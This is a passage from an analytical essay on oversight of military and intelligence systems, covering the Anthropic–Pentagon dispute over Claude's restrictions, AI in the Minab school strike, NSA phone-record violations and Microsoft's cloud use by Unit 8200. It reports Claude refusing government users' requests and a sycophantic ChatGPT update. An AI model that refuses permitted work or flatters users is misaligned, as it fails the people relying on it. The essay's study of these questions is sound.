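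Her argument is convincing about remedies, but it leaves out deterrence. Officials who might lose a useful model, or face a scandal, have a reason to respect the terms. Secrecy weakens that reason by making a breach less likely to be discovered. Her argument also doesn't cover contract terms that apply before any harm, such as tests that a model must pass or limits for particular missions. Anthropic suggested acceptance criteria and controls tied to specific uses as milder alternatives to the designation. The excerpts from OpenAI's contract include one such term, a reference to the testing that the autonomous weapons directive requires.

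The contracts and the public argument about them mostly concern forbidden uses. A developer that learns by deploying also has to catch errors in permitted uses, which are probably far more common. If a model misreads a report and an officer relies on the result, nobody has broken the contract, so even perfect enforcement would not alert the developer to the error.

### The case for leaving the developer out

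Supporters of the Pentagon's position can reply that the military doesn't need the developer to watch for errors, because it tests the models itself, knows far more about war than a software company does, and can monitor its own systems. The District Court gave this some support when it found no evidence that the existing tests would miss weaknesses introduced by Anthropic.

These tests are run before deployment, however, and the sycophantic ChatGPT update had passed OpenAI's tests too. The government's case also rested partly on how hard these models are to predict. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the supplier, was enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If the models are that unpredictable, tests before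 deployment cannot be enough, and someone has to monitor the models in use. Toh and Mullins doubt that the military is well placed to do so. They argue that it mostly rents its AI, which limits its capacity to oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions.

A second reply is about legitimacy. Michael said the dispute showed that nobody can put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". Most people would agree that elected governments, not Altman or Amodei, should decide how a country fights, and both executives say they agree. Altman wrote that the government should make "the key decisions about society", and Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military.

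This settles less than it seems to, because a developer can learn that its model confuses two kinds of vehicle without having any say in which vehicles to attack. An elected government also includes more than its defence department. Tillipman would rather have Congress and the courts decide these questions than have contracts set the rules. That would be more democratic than letting either a company or the Pentagon decide in private.

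The best reply is that a supplier able to switch off a system in the middle of an operation is itself a danger, because a commander could lose a model that the plan depends on. Michael said that in a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations, and says it offered contract language disclaiming one. If Michael's account is accurate, though, his alarm is understandable, since a missile in the air leaves little time to wait for permission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that the Pentagon should not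 have to bear.

Two courts have considered this danger and reached opposite results, partly because they applied different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 27 August 2026 the District Court found no reason to think Anthropic was one, ruled that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and struck down both the designation under that statute and the wider ban. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation, over one dissent, under a statute that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the question about the overseas operation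 had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

The two courts largely agree about the technology. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but the model will still refuse whatever Anthropic trained it to refuse. According to Krumins's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, and other agencies may use it.

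If the Pentagon is worried about outside control during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should worry it more than Anthropic's did. OpenAI says it runs the filters and can update them while the models are in use. A faulty update could block a legitimate request during a battle, much as the Air Force's restriction in 2003 took working Patriots out of the war.

A developer could be allowed to see a model's errors without being able to stop the model. Its cleared staff could receive records of errors, while any change to the model or its filters would take effect only after the Pentagon had tested it and kept the old version ready. The arrangement for Claude Gov already comes close, because the Pentagon approves each replacement, but the developer does not receive the error records.

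### Could the government run the loop itself?

The government could find a model's errors better than any developer could, because it holds the prompts and answers and, over time, also learns what happened. A later intelligence report may contradict the model's summary, or an inspection may show that a building the model identified as a depot was not one. Even a developer with complete logs would not have this later evidence. The monitoring tool on Claude Gov already produces risk scores that someone with access could use to choose which conversations to review.

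The government cannot retrain a commercial model, but it could restrict a faulty one to safer tasks or switch to a competitor's. The May agreements should make switching easier, since the Pentagon now has eight suppliers, but the difficulty of removing Claude suggests that switching could still be hard. In March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, and Anthropic offered to help. In late October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. However, the reports they cite about the difficulty date from March, and the California court's orders had since removed some of the pressure. The ChatGPT rollback took about a day. A military unit that found a serious fault in Claude could stop using it just as quickly, but it might have no replacement.

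The White House has ordered part of what a government feedback loop would need. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for a national security AI test range and standard methods for validating models, as Ondrejka (2026) describes in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. The memorandum also commits the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". A first roadmap was due in early September, and the range depended on money that Congress had yet to approve. Cory Ondrejka's company sells planning software to military commands, so he has a commercial interest in how the range turns out, but his reason for wanting one is good. He argues that failures in cyber defence are obvious because servers go down, whereas planning systems "fail quietly" and the error emerges in the crisis they were supposed to help with.

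A test range would improve the check before release, but it would not by itself show what goes wrong afterwards, so its existence would be poor evidence of a working feedback loop. The number of error reports would be a better starting point. The Pentagon says that GenAI.mil handled tens of millions of prompts in five months. If that means 30 million, and one in 10,000 led to a serious error (an invented rate), there were 3,000 serious errors. If users reported one in 20 of those, the Pentagon has 150 reports. Publishing the total would reveal no operational secrets, and a total near zero would suggest that the reporting doesn't work.

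The Pentagon could also estimate how many errors its operators miss. During exercises, testers could plant 100 wrong answers among the real ones and count how many the operators report. If they report 30, the 150 reports from live use probably represent about 500 errors that are similarly hard to spot. People are more alert when they expect a test, so this estimate may be too low, but even a low estimate would be more informative than the user numbers in the May announcement.

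Outsiders would also need to know that someone acts on reports of errors. For that, they would need a named office with authority to restrict a model, and some dated cases from which an inspector with clearance could work out how long errors took to be detected and corrected. The most persuasive case would be one in which the Pentagon delayed or withdrew a model because its operators had found it making mistakes. Anthropic is the only supplier the Pentagon has publicly tried to remove, and the Pentagon's stated reasons were the company's restrictions, its questions and its statements to the press, not wrong answers from Claude.

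## The strike on a school in Minab, February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The missiles were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships. According to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026), investigators found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

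The prosecutor in Minab put the final toll at 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Earlier Iranian figures were higher. In March, officials gave a toll of at least 175, according to The New York Times (2026), and CNN later cited state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults had died, a total of 182. An Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, attributed a total of 168 to state media, so someone may have mistaken a count of all the dead for a count of the children. Airwars, a research group that records the names and ages of people killed in conflicts, puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100 in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

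A UN fact-finding mission published the most recent findings on 17 September. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building and had acted recklessly by not confirming that it was a military site, which would make the strike a war crime (The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

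The Pentagon conducted its own investigation but does not appear to have published the report. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections of 3 November. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in the small partisan outlet Crust News, relays Bloomberg's account that the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date images and an overreliance on AI.

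### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has a reference number and an office responsible for keeping its entry current. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a *Washington Post* investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the office responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

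The entry described the building as a military site, which had once been correct. Satellite images examined by *The New York Times* show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the building's walls were blue and pink.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and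 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Old images only partly explain the strike. The images used were reportedly seven years old, so they would date from about 2019. By then the school's fence and entrances had been there for about three years and its play area for about two, so anyone who looked closely at the images had a fair chance of spotting the school.

Commanders also had a warning. Three sources told CNN that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets had built-in alerts about outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said senior commanders went ahead for "expediency". The alerts could not have revealed that the building was a school, but they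 did show that the intelligence needed checking.

The UN mission explains the mistake somewhat differently. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the decision rested on more than an old database entry, but someone still needed to check what the building was.

Observability failed here at the last step, reporting. The analyst had apparently noticed the error and traced its cause by 2019, but the note did not lead to a correction. The database entry was wrong for about ten years, and US intelligence had the correct information for the last seven. People inside the organisation had also known of the fault at Dhahran in 1991, but only for days. An operator that keeps all the records, as the Pentagon does with language models on its classified networks, can still make an error that its own staff have already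 found.

This can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the airstrike killed three people. The military had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that maintenance of the databases had suffered because the staff were spread too thin.

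### What Maven and Claude do

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the much broader Maven Smart System that Palantir has since built. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. When an officer selects a target on the screen, Maven proposes which unit should attack it, from what direction and with which weapon. After the attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

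Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. According to *The New York Times*, Claude does not create targets directly but helps Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scans and summarises documents. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Some of the disagreement may be about where Claude stops and Maven begins. If Maven ranks sites using Claude's summaries, people could reasonably say either that Claude helped choose the targets or that it only summarised documents.

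### What is known about AI's part in this strike

The military planned the campaign using Maven, which included Claude. Before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the *Post*. The school building was on the US target list, and its entry was out of date because people had not updated it. This does not establish that an AI model mistook the school for a military building.

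Officials familiar with the early investigation told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed the people who gather intelligence and examine satellite photographs. They thought a fixed site like the Minab base would have been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, well before Claude existed.

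Bloomberg's October account is harder to reconcile with these denials. The investigators had months longer, so their reported finding of overreliance on AI deserves some weight, but outsiders can't tell what they meant by it without the text. Overreliance is a fault in how people use a system, even one that works exactly as its developer intended. Maven may have displayed the old entry as recorded, with precise coordinates and a suggested weapon, and officers may have taken this as a sign that someone had checked it. Hawley described similar trust among Patriot crews. On this reading, the officials in March and the investigators could both be right.

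It is still unknown whether Maven recommended the school or carried it over from an older list, whether Claude summarised any document about the site, and who approved the strike. Maven's records, if complete, should settle the first two questions.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have prevented the mistake. An internet search could have found the school, which Reuters located in Iranian business listings, and software could have compared new satellite images with old ones. Some targeting experts similarly want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. These are good ideas, but the military apparently did not use AI this way here. In common practice, reviewers ask for a computer comparison of images only after noticing something odd, so a target that nobody questions doesn't get one, even though the comparison might reveal a problem.

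### Faster selection and the time left for checking

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools can do in seconds what once took hours or even days. He added that humans would always make the final decision to fire. Checking whether a building is still a military site speeds up much less, because someone has to obtain recent images, compare them with older ones and look for signs of civilians.

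The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. As an invented example, suppose 100 analysts each work 12 hours a day and a proper check takes four hours. They can check 300 targets a day, slightly fewer than the number struck. If the software produces 1,000 targets a day, either 700 go unchecked or the time for each falls to 72 minutes. A human still approves every strike, as Cooper promised, but knows less about the target.

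There is also an optional procedure, target vetting, for testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The military argues that rapid strikes disable Iran's forces before they can recover or hit back. This is a serious argument for striking a mobile missile launcher quickly, since it may be gone in an hour, but a weak one for the building in Minab. The building could not move, it had probably been on file for years, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. If analysts needed more time, commanders could have left the building off the first day's list while losing very little military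 advantage.

### Whether Maven improved targeting

Pentagon officials reportedly believe that targeting in the Iran campaign, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without Maven (Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*). They could be right, since people also bomb the wrong buildings without AI. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars. He says the cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but single crashes have shut down whole programmes.

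He also notes that automation increases the number of strikes, which complicates the officials' claim. Suppose that older methods misidentify two targets in every 1,000 and Maven halves that rate. If the military then strikes 13,000 targets instead of 4,000, the number of wrong strikes rises from 8 to 13, and more civilians may die despite the lower error rate.

To test the claim, the Pentagon would need to compare how often the target list misidentified the site in strikes planned with and without Maven. The strikes compared should have similar targets, because fixed buildings with fresh intelligence are much easier targets than moving vehicles. The Pentagon would also need to know total civilian deaths and the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected. A falling rejection rate could mean either better lists or less careful reviewers. To find out which, testers could plant known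 schools and clinics in practice lists and count how many the reviewers catch at a wartime pace, with and without Maven.

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old and cover only a small part of what it does. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Maven has probably improved since, but recognising a vehicle in an image is a different task from noticing that a database entry is ten years out of date.

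The military has not carried out the review of the Minab strike most likely to produce better evidence. It normally assesses a strike's results in three stages. According to Cohen's sources, it finished the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant images and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered this stage, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation had replaced it.

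Cohen's sources suspected another motive for the missing review. A year earlier, a third-stage review had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The findings leaked, the White House was furious, and the DIA's director later lost his job. Whether or not that episode explains the missing review, it gives analysts who remember it a reason not to look too hard for errors.

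### What changed after the strike

The military had evidence almost immediately that the missiles had hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press in a reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The military was much slower to share the lessons. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the first version of the investigation in April. Central Command then kept it and let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, even though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. The official who spoke to CNN said the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

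In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings and asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent another such strike. Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said that month that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report".

The clearest reported change in targeting came in March, when the United States was assigning more analysts to vet targets as conditions on the ground changed. The extra analysts addressed the shortage of time for as long as they were assigned. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the database's flaws and delayed replacement, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. The Pentagon has apparently not announced that it has connected the analyst's tool to the target database or made vetting compulsory for old entries.

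The Pentagon continued and widened its rollout of Maven. According to Developments Today, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's plans, and required every branch of the military to adopt it by September 2026. Critics inside and outside the Pentagon objected that the deadline would push units to use Maven before anyone had fixed the weak oversight and outdated databases that the investigation had found. Officials who defended the deadline cited Maven's overall performance and the military need for speed.

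## The US bulk collection of phone records, 2001 to 2019

The error in the Minab target list became obvious within hours because missiles hit a school. Errors in secret surveillance have no such visible effect, and the people affected do not know to complain. From 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2006 a court set rules for searching the records. The NSA broke those rules daily until 2009 while telling the court that it was following them. The government confirmed the programme publicly only after a leak in 2013.

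### What the NSA collected and how it searched

President George W. Bush authorised the collection in October 2001, on the grounds that the attacks of 11 September had created an extraordinary emergency, and renewed it every month or two. The records show which numbers were on a call, when it happened and how long it lasted, but not what anyone said. Much of what is public about the programme comes from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties.

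In 2006 the government sought a firmer legal basis for collecting call records. A newspaper had exposed a related wiretapping programme, and the phone companies were uneasy about supplying the records. The government applied to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Government lawyers argued that everyone's call records were relevant because the search for unknown terrorists works only on the full set. Congress had renewed Section 215 two months earlier, after a long public debate that included no mention of this plan. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in May in a ten-page order, but the court issued no opinion explaining its reasoning until August 2013.

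Howard's order let analysts search from a number only if a designated official had found "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to a listed terrorist organisation. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or worship. The NSA had to log its analysts' access and delete the records after five years.

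An analyst could follow calls outwards from an approved number for three steps, or "hops". In the board's example, every phone has 75 new contacts, so the third step reaches 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers from one approved number. The NSA searched from about 300 numbers in 2012, which at that rate would return more than 120 million numbers if few of the contacts overlapped. The five-year limit did not apply to search results. Under later rules analysts could also search those results again without any suspicion, so the court's main safeguard no longer protected people's records once they came within three calls of a suspect.

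### The alert list

As new records arrived each day, NSA software compared them with a list of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts and alerted them to any match. The NSA had built this "alert list" before the court set any rules, and adapted it after Howard's order. In January 2009, after an NSA briefing and further exchanges, Justice Department officials established that the software was checking the records for numbers that nobody had approved. The government notified the court on 15 January.

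Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 11%, had met the required standard. The government explained that some NSA staff thought the court's rules covered only "archived data", not records on their way into the database. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so it could have avoided the rule whenever it liked. The agency's lawyers had approved the list partly because it resembled procedures the NSA used for other intelligence. Walton thought the real cause might be that the NSA had treated Americans' call records like any other collection.

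Each check was a fairly small intrusion, because a match only alerted an analyst and the software did not trace the contacts of unapproved numbers. The NSA reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the records since 2006. The alert list had prompted 31 of them, but the agency found none that came from searching an unapproved number.

From Howard's order to the notice of 15 January, the detection lag was 967 days. The correction lag was less than five weeks. The NSA tried and failed to repair the software, and by 17 February it had shut the list down. Several other violations came to light between late 2008 and mid-2009:

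| Violation | When it happened | The NSA's response |
|---|---|---|
| A second automatic tool searched the records for unapproved numbers | May 2006 to February 2009 | Blocked all automated searches |
| 31 analysts searched the records without realising it, using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers | Five days in April 2008 | Suspended their access, retrained them and changed the software |
| Two analysts used 280 unapproved foreign numbers | December 2008 to January 2009 | Audited three months of searches and found 14 more improper ones |
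| Other agencies could open search results that included information about Americans | Reported in June 2009 | Cut off their access |

### Why the errors lasted

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. The people who wrote and checked the agency's reports to the court also used the same terms to mean different things. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the first report, which stated that the foreign numbers on the alert list had all met the standard. The lawyer asked colleagues to make sure everything in the draft was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the statement. The NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report up to December 2008. A briefing may have exposed the error after years of reports had not because it brought together people who knew the court's order and people who knew the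 software.

The court renewed the programme about every 90 days, so it had roughly ten chances to catch the error. But it had no technical staff inside the NSA and no opposing party to question the agency's account, and Walton acknowledged that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor itself. Former judges of the court later told the board that they were comfortable hearing only government lawyers on individual warrants, but would have made better decisions about whole programmes if someone had argued the other side.

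The people whose records the NSA searched could not report unapproved searches either, because they did not know about them. The court's orders forbade the phone companies to reveal that they were handing over records, and nobody told people when their numbers matched the list. By contrast, a sycophantic chatbot annoys some users, and their complaints can alert the developer.

### Walton's conditions

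Walton found that the NSA had violated the court's rules so often that the rules had "never functioned effectively". He barred the agency from searching the records unless the court approved each number, except when there was an imminent threat to life.

He also refused to accept new software as proof that the NSA had solved a problem. He had good reason, because the 280 improper searches came after the agency had retrained its analysts and made them confirm on screen that they were entering the restricted records. Before he would consider restoring normal access, the government had to swear that it had tested its technical fixes and that they worked. Few of the corrections described so far would have met this demanding standard when their makers announced them.

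Collection continued throughout, mainly because the government had repeatedly told the court that it was vital to national security. A pause would probably have done less harm than that claim implied. Federal rules required phone companies to keep calling records for 18 months, and Walton's restrictions lasted only six months. If the programme had then proved essential, the government could have asked the companies for most of the missing records, although some companies moved older ones to back-up tapes that are slow to search. In September 2009 Walton restored the NSA's power to approve its own searches, under more detailed rules.

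### The case for secrecy and internal oversight

A terrorist who knows which records the NSA holds can try to avoid creating them. The agency told the court that its targets were already disguising their communications, and a public argument about the programme would have told them more. If secrecy is necessary, oversight has to take place in secret too, and there is respectable evidence that it worked here. The Justice Department reported the alert list promptly. The NSA's own review found the second tool. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, found no bad faith and no significant intentional misuse. (A ban on intentional surveillance, like the one in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, might therefore have missed these violations altogether.)

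After 2009 the government began reporting even trivial errors to the court. In one notice, it said it had filed a compliance report on a Monday instead of the previous Friday. An agency that reports such a small error probably also reports most of the serious errors it finds. The NSA found that nearly 3,000 files of call records had stayed on a server past the five-year limit. It also found that a phone company had changed its software without warning and begun sending the agency large numbers of customers' credit card details. A significant amount was still arriving six months after the NSA noticed.

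This oversight mostly tested whether the NSA was obeying its rules, and much less whether the programme was lawful or worth having. Walton did question the programme's value in 2009. The government had cited its 275 reports and three preliminary FBI investigations. He replied that merely opening an investigation did not seem particularly significant, and asked for a proper justification. The directors of the NSA and the FBI supplied sworn statements in August, and the court kept renewing the programme.

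### What followed the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed the programme using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Less than eight months later, the board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it, because the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and because the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The government's 2006 legal memorandum had not discussed the second problem, which an opposing lawyer would very likely have raised.

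The board also examined 12 cases in which the intelligence agencies said the phone records had contributed to a success. In five of them, the records had only helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no link to the United States. This has some value, because it lets investigators concentrate on other leads. In nearly all the others, the records repeated or confirmed what the FBI had learned by other means. In 2009, for example, they linked a phone number to one of the men plotting to bomb the New York subway, but the FBI already knew of him and had discovered the plot through intercepted emails.

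The programme arguably led to an unknown suspect in only one case. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a phone in San Diego was indirectly connected to a number it was tracking in Somalia. The phone belonged to Basaaly Moalin, who turned out to be helping send money to Al Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. The FBI had investigated him years earlier, and his number was already linked to other open investigations, so it might well have found him without the programme. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome.

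Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The comparison is fair in principle, because large attacks are rare and seven years is a short trial. But three attacks were attempted in that time, on the subway, on an airliner on Christmas Day and in Times Square, and the programme gave no warning of any of them. The board was divided about the programme's value. Its members split three to two on the key findings, according to *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, written when the two served on a later board.

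The government had also argued that the programme might have prevented the attacks of 2001. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen and Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, without knowing that he was phoning from San Diego. A database of all calls would have shown where he was. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked the phone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA had also known that Mihdhar held a US visa, but had not told the FBI.

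Walton and the board probably reached different results because the board checked in each case whether the FBI already had the information. Secrecy does not explain why nobody did this sooner, since the board did much of its work with classified files. An earlier board could have done the same, but all its seats were vacant from January 2008 to August 2012, throughout Walton's dispute with the NSA.

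### The 2015 law and the mass deletion

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those connected to particular targets with the court's approval. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the NSA still received more than 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates. According to FCW, a trade publication, the 2018 records came from 11 targets. They concerned more than 19 million phone numbers, or about 1.7 million per target.

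On 28 June 2018 the NSA (2018) announced that on 23 May it had begun deleting every call record obtained under the new law. Several months earlier, its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from the phone companies, which meant the NSA had received some records it had no authority to hold. It could not separate these from the rest, so it decided to delete all the records, of which it had received more than 685 million in 2016 and 2017 alone.

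EFF (2018), a digital rights group, objected that the NSA had repeatedly blamed technical problems for its failures to follow the law. That is a reasonable complaint about the pattern, but the agency gave up a lot when it deleted all the data from nearly three years to comply, which suggests that it took the law seriously. The decision may also mean that the NSA did not expect to need the records much.

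The NSA said it had dealt with the root cause for future records, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2020 that errors had kept recurring despite considerable efforts to fix them. The NSA had stopped the programme in 2019, partly because companies' business records were difficult to use for intelligence. The programme had cost more than $100 million over three years of operation. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the legal authority permanent.

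### What deletion restores

Once the NSA has erased a record, nobody can search it, steal it or find a new use for it. This is a benefit because much of the danger in a database of calls comes from how someone may use it later. The 2014 report cites press accounts of other agencies pressing the NSA to share its data for investigations of drug trafficking and even copyright infringement. But erasing every copy of a record is difficult. When the NSA removed the credit card details from its analysts' databases, copies remained on its back-up tapes.

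Deleting records at the NSA also leaves other agencies' files unchanged. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. An investigation that begins with one of these numbers soon produces its own evidence and can continue without the original record. The Moalin case shows how a single number can lead to convictions, although it did not arise from any of the known violations. The FBI reopened its old investigation after the NSA's tip, and by 2013 Moalin and three other men had been convicted.

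In 2018 the NSA said it had confirmed that its intelligence reports were based on properly received records. It also said it could not tell the good records from the bad. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true because checking the few numbers in a report is much easier than checking hundreds of millions of records. The NSA did not explain in its announcement how it checked the reports.

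Deletion can also destroy the evidence of the error. OODA Loop's *NSA deletes years of call records, says it exceeded legal limit* (2018) notes that people suing over surveillance might argue that the NSA had violated orders to preserve evidence. A person whose records the agency wrongly obtained may no longer be able to prove it. The NSA's announcement also didn't say what share of the records was wrong. Before deleting them, the agency could have asked the phone companies to check a random sample of 1,000. If 50 had been wrong, outsiders would have known that the error affected about 5% of the records.

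The effects on behaviour are the hardest to measure or reverse. The board expected people to hesitate before phoning journalists, advocacy groups or anyone else they would not want the government to link them to. Organisations from across the political spectrum, including the National Rifle Association, told courts that the programme made it harder to communicate confidentially. These are predictions and testimony from interested parties, and nobody knows how many calls people decided not to make. The government could fairly argue that people who had never heard of the programme had no reason to change their habits, so any such effect must have come largely after the leak. A source who stopped phoning a reporter in 2013 would have had to take the NSA's word in 2018 that the records were gone, although before the leak the agency had spent more than two years giving its own court a false description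 of the alert list.

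## Microsoft's cloud and intercepted Palestinian phone calls, 2021 to 2025

The NSA could find its own violations because it kept Americans' call records on its own systems. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's rough equivalent of the NSA, reportedly stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company learned the details of this apparent violation from journalists in August 2025, less than three months after announcing that it had found no evidence of misuse.

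### What the journalists reported

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, two outlets that cover Israel and the Palestinians. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Sariel won support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's platform for renting out storage and computing power in its data centres. By early 2022 engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were in daily contact.

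The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it could store the calls of millions of people, whether or not it suspected them of anything. An officer who served under Sariel described the aim as "tracking everyone, all the time". Sariel had adopted this aim after a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services.

The size of the store is uncertain. The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of army units used Azure, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later put the surveillance data at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.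 The unit's slogan, "a million calls an hour", was probably a goal or a peak rate. It would mean 24 million calls a day, nearly two for each of the 14 million people whom Reason's *Israel Used Microsoft To Build a Massive Domestic Eavesdropping System* (2025) counts in Israel and the Palestinian territories together.

Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often led to arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but didn't have a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the recordings. Others said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. +972 Magazine did not identify any particular strike, arrest or prevented attack, so readers cannot check these claims.

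### What Microsoft confirmed

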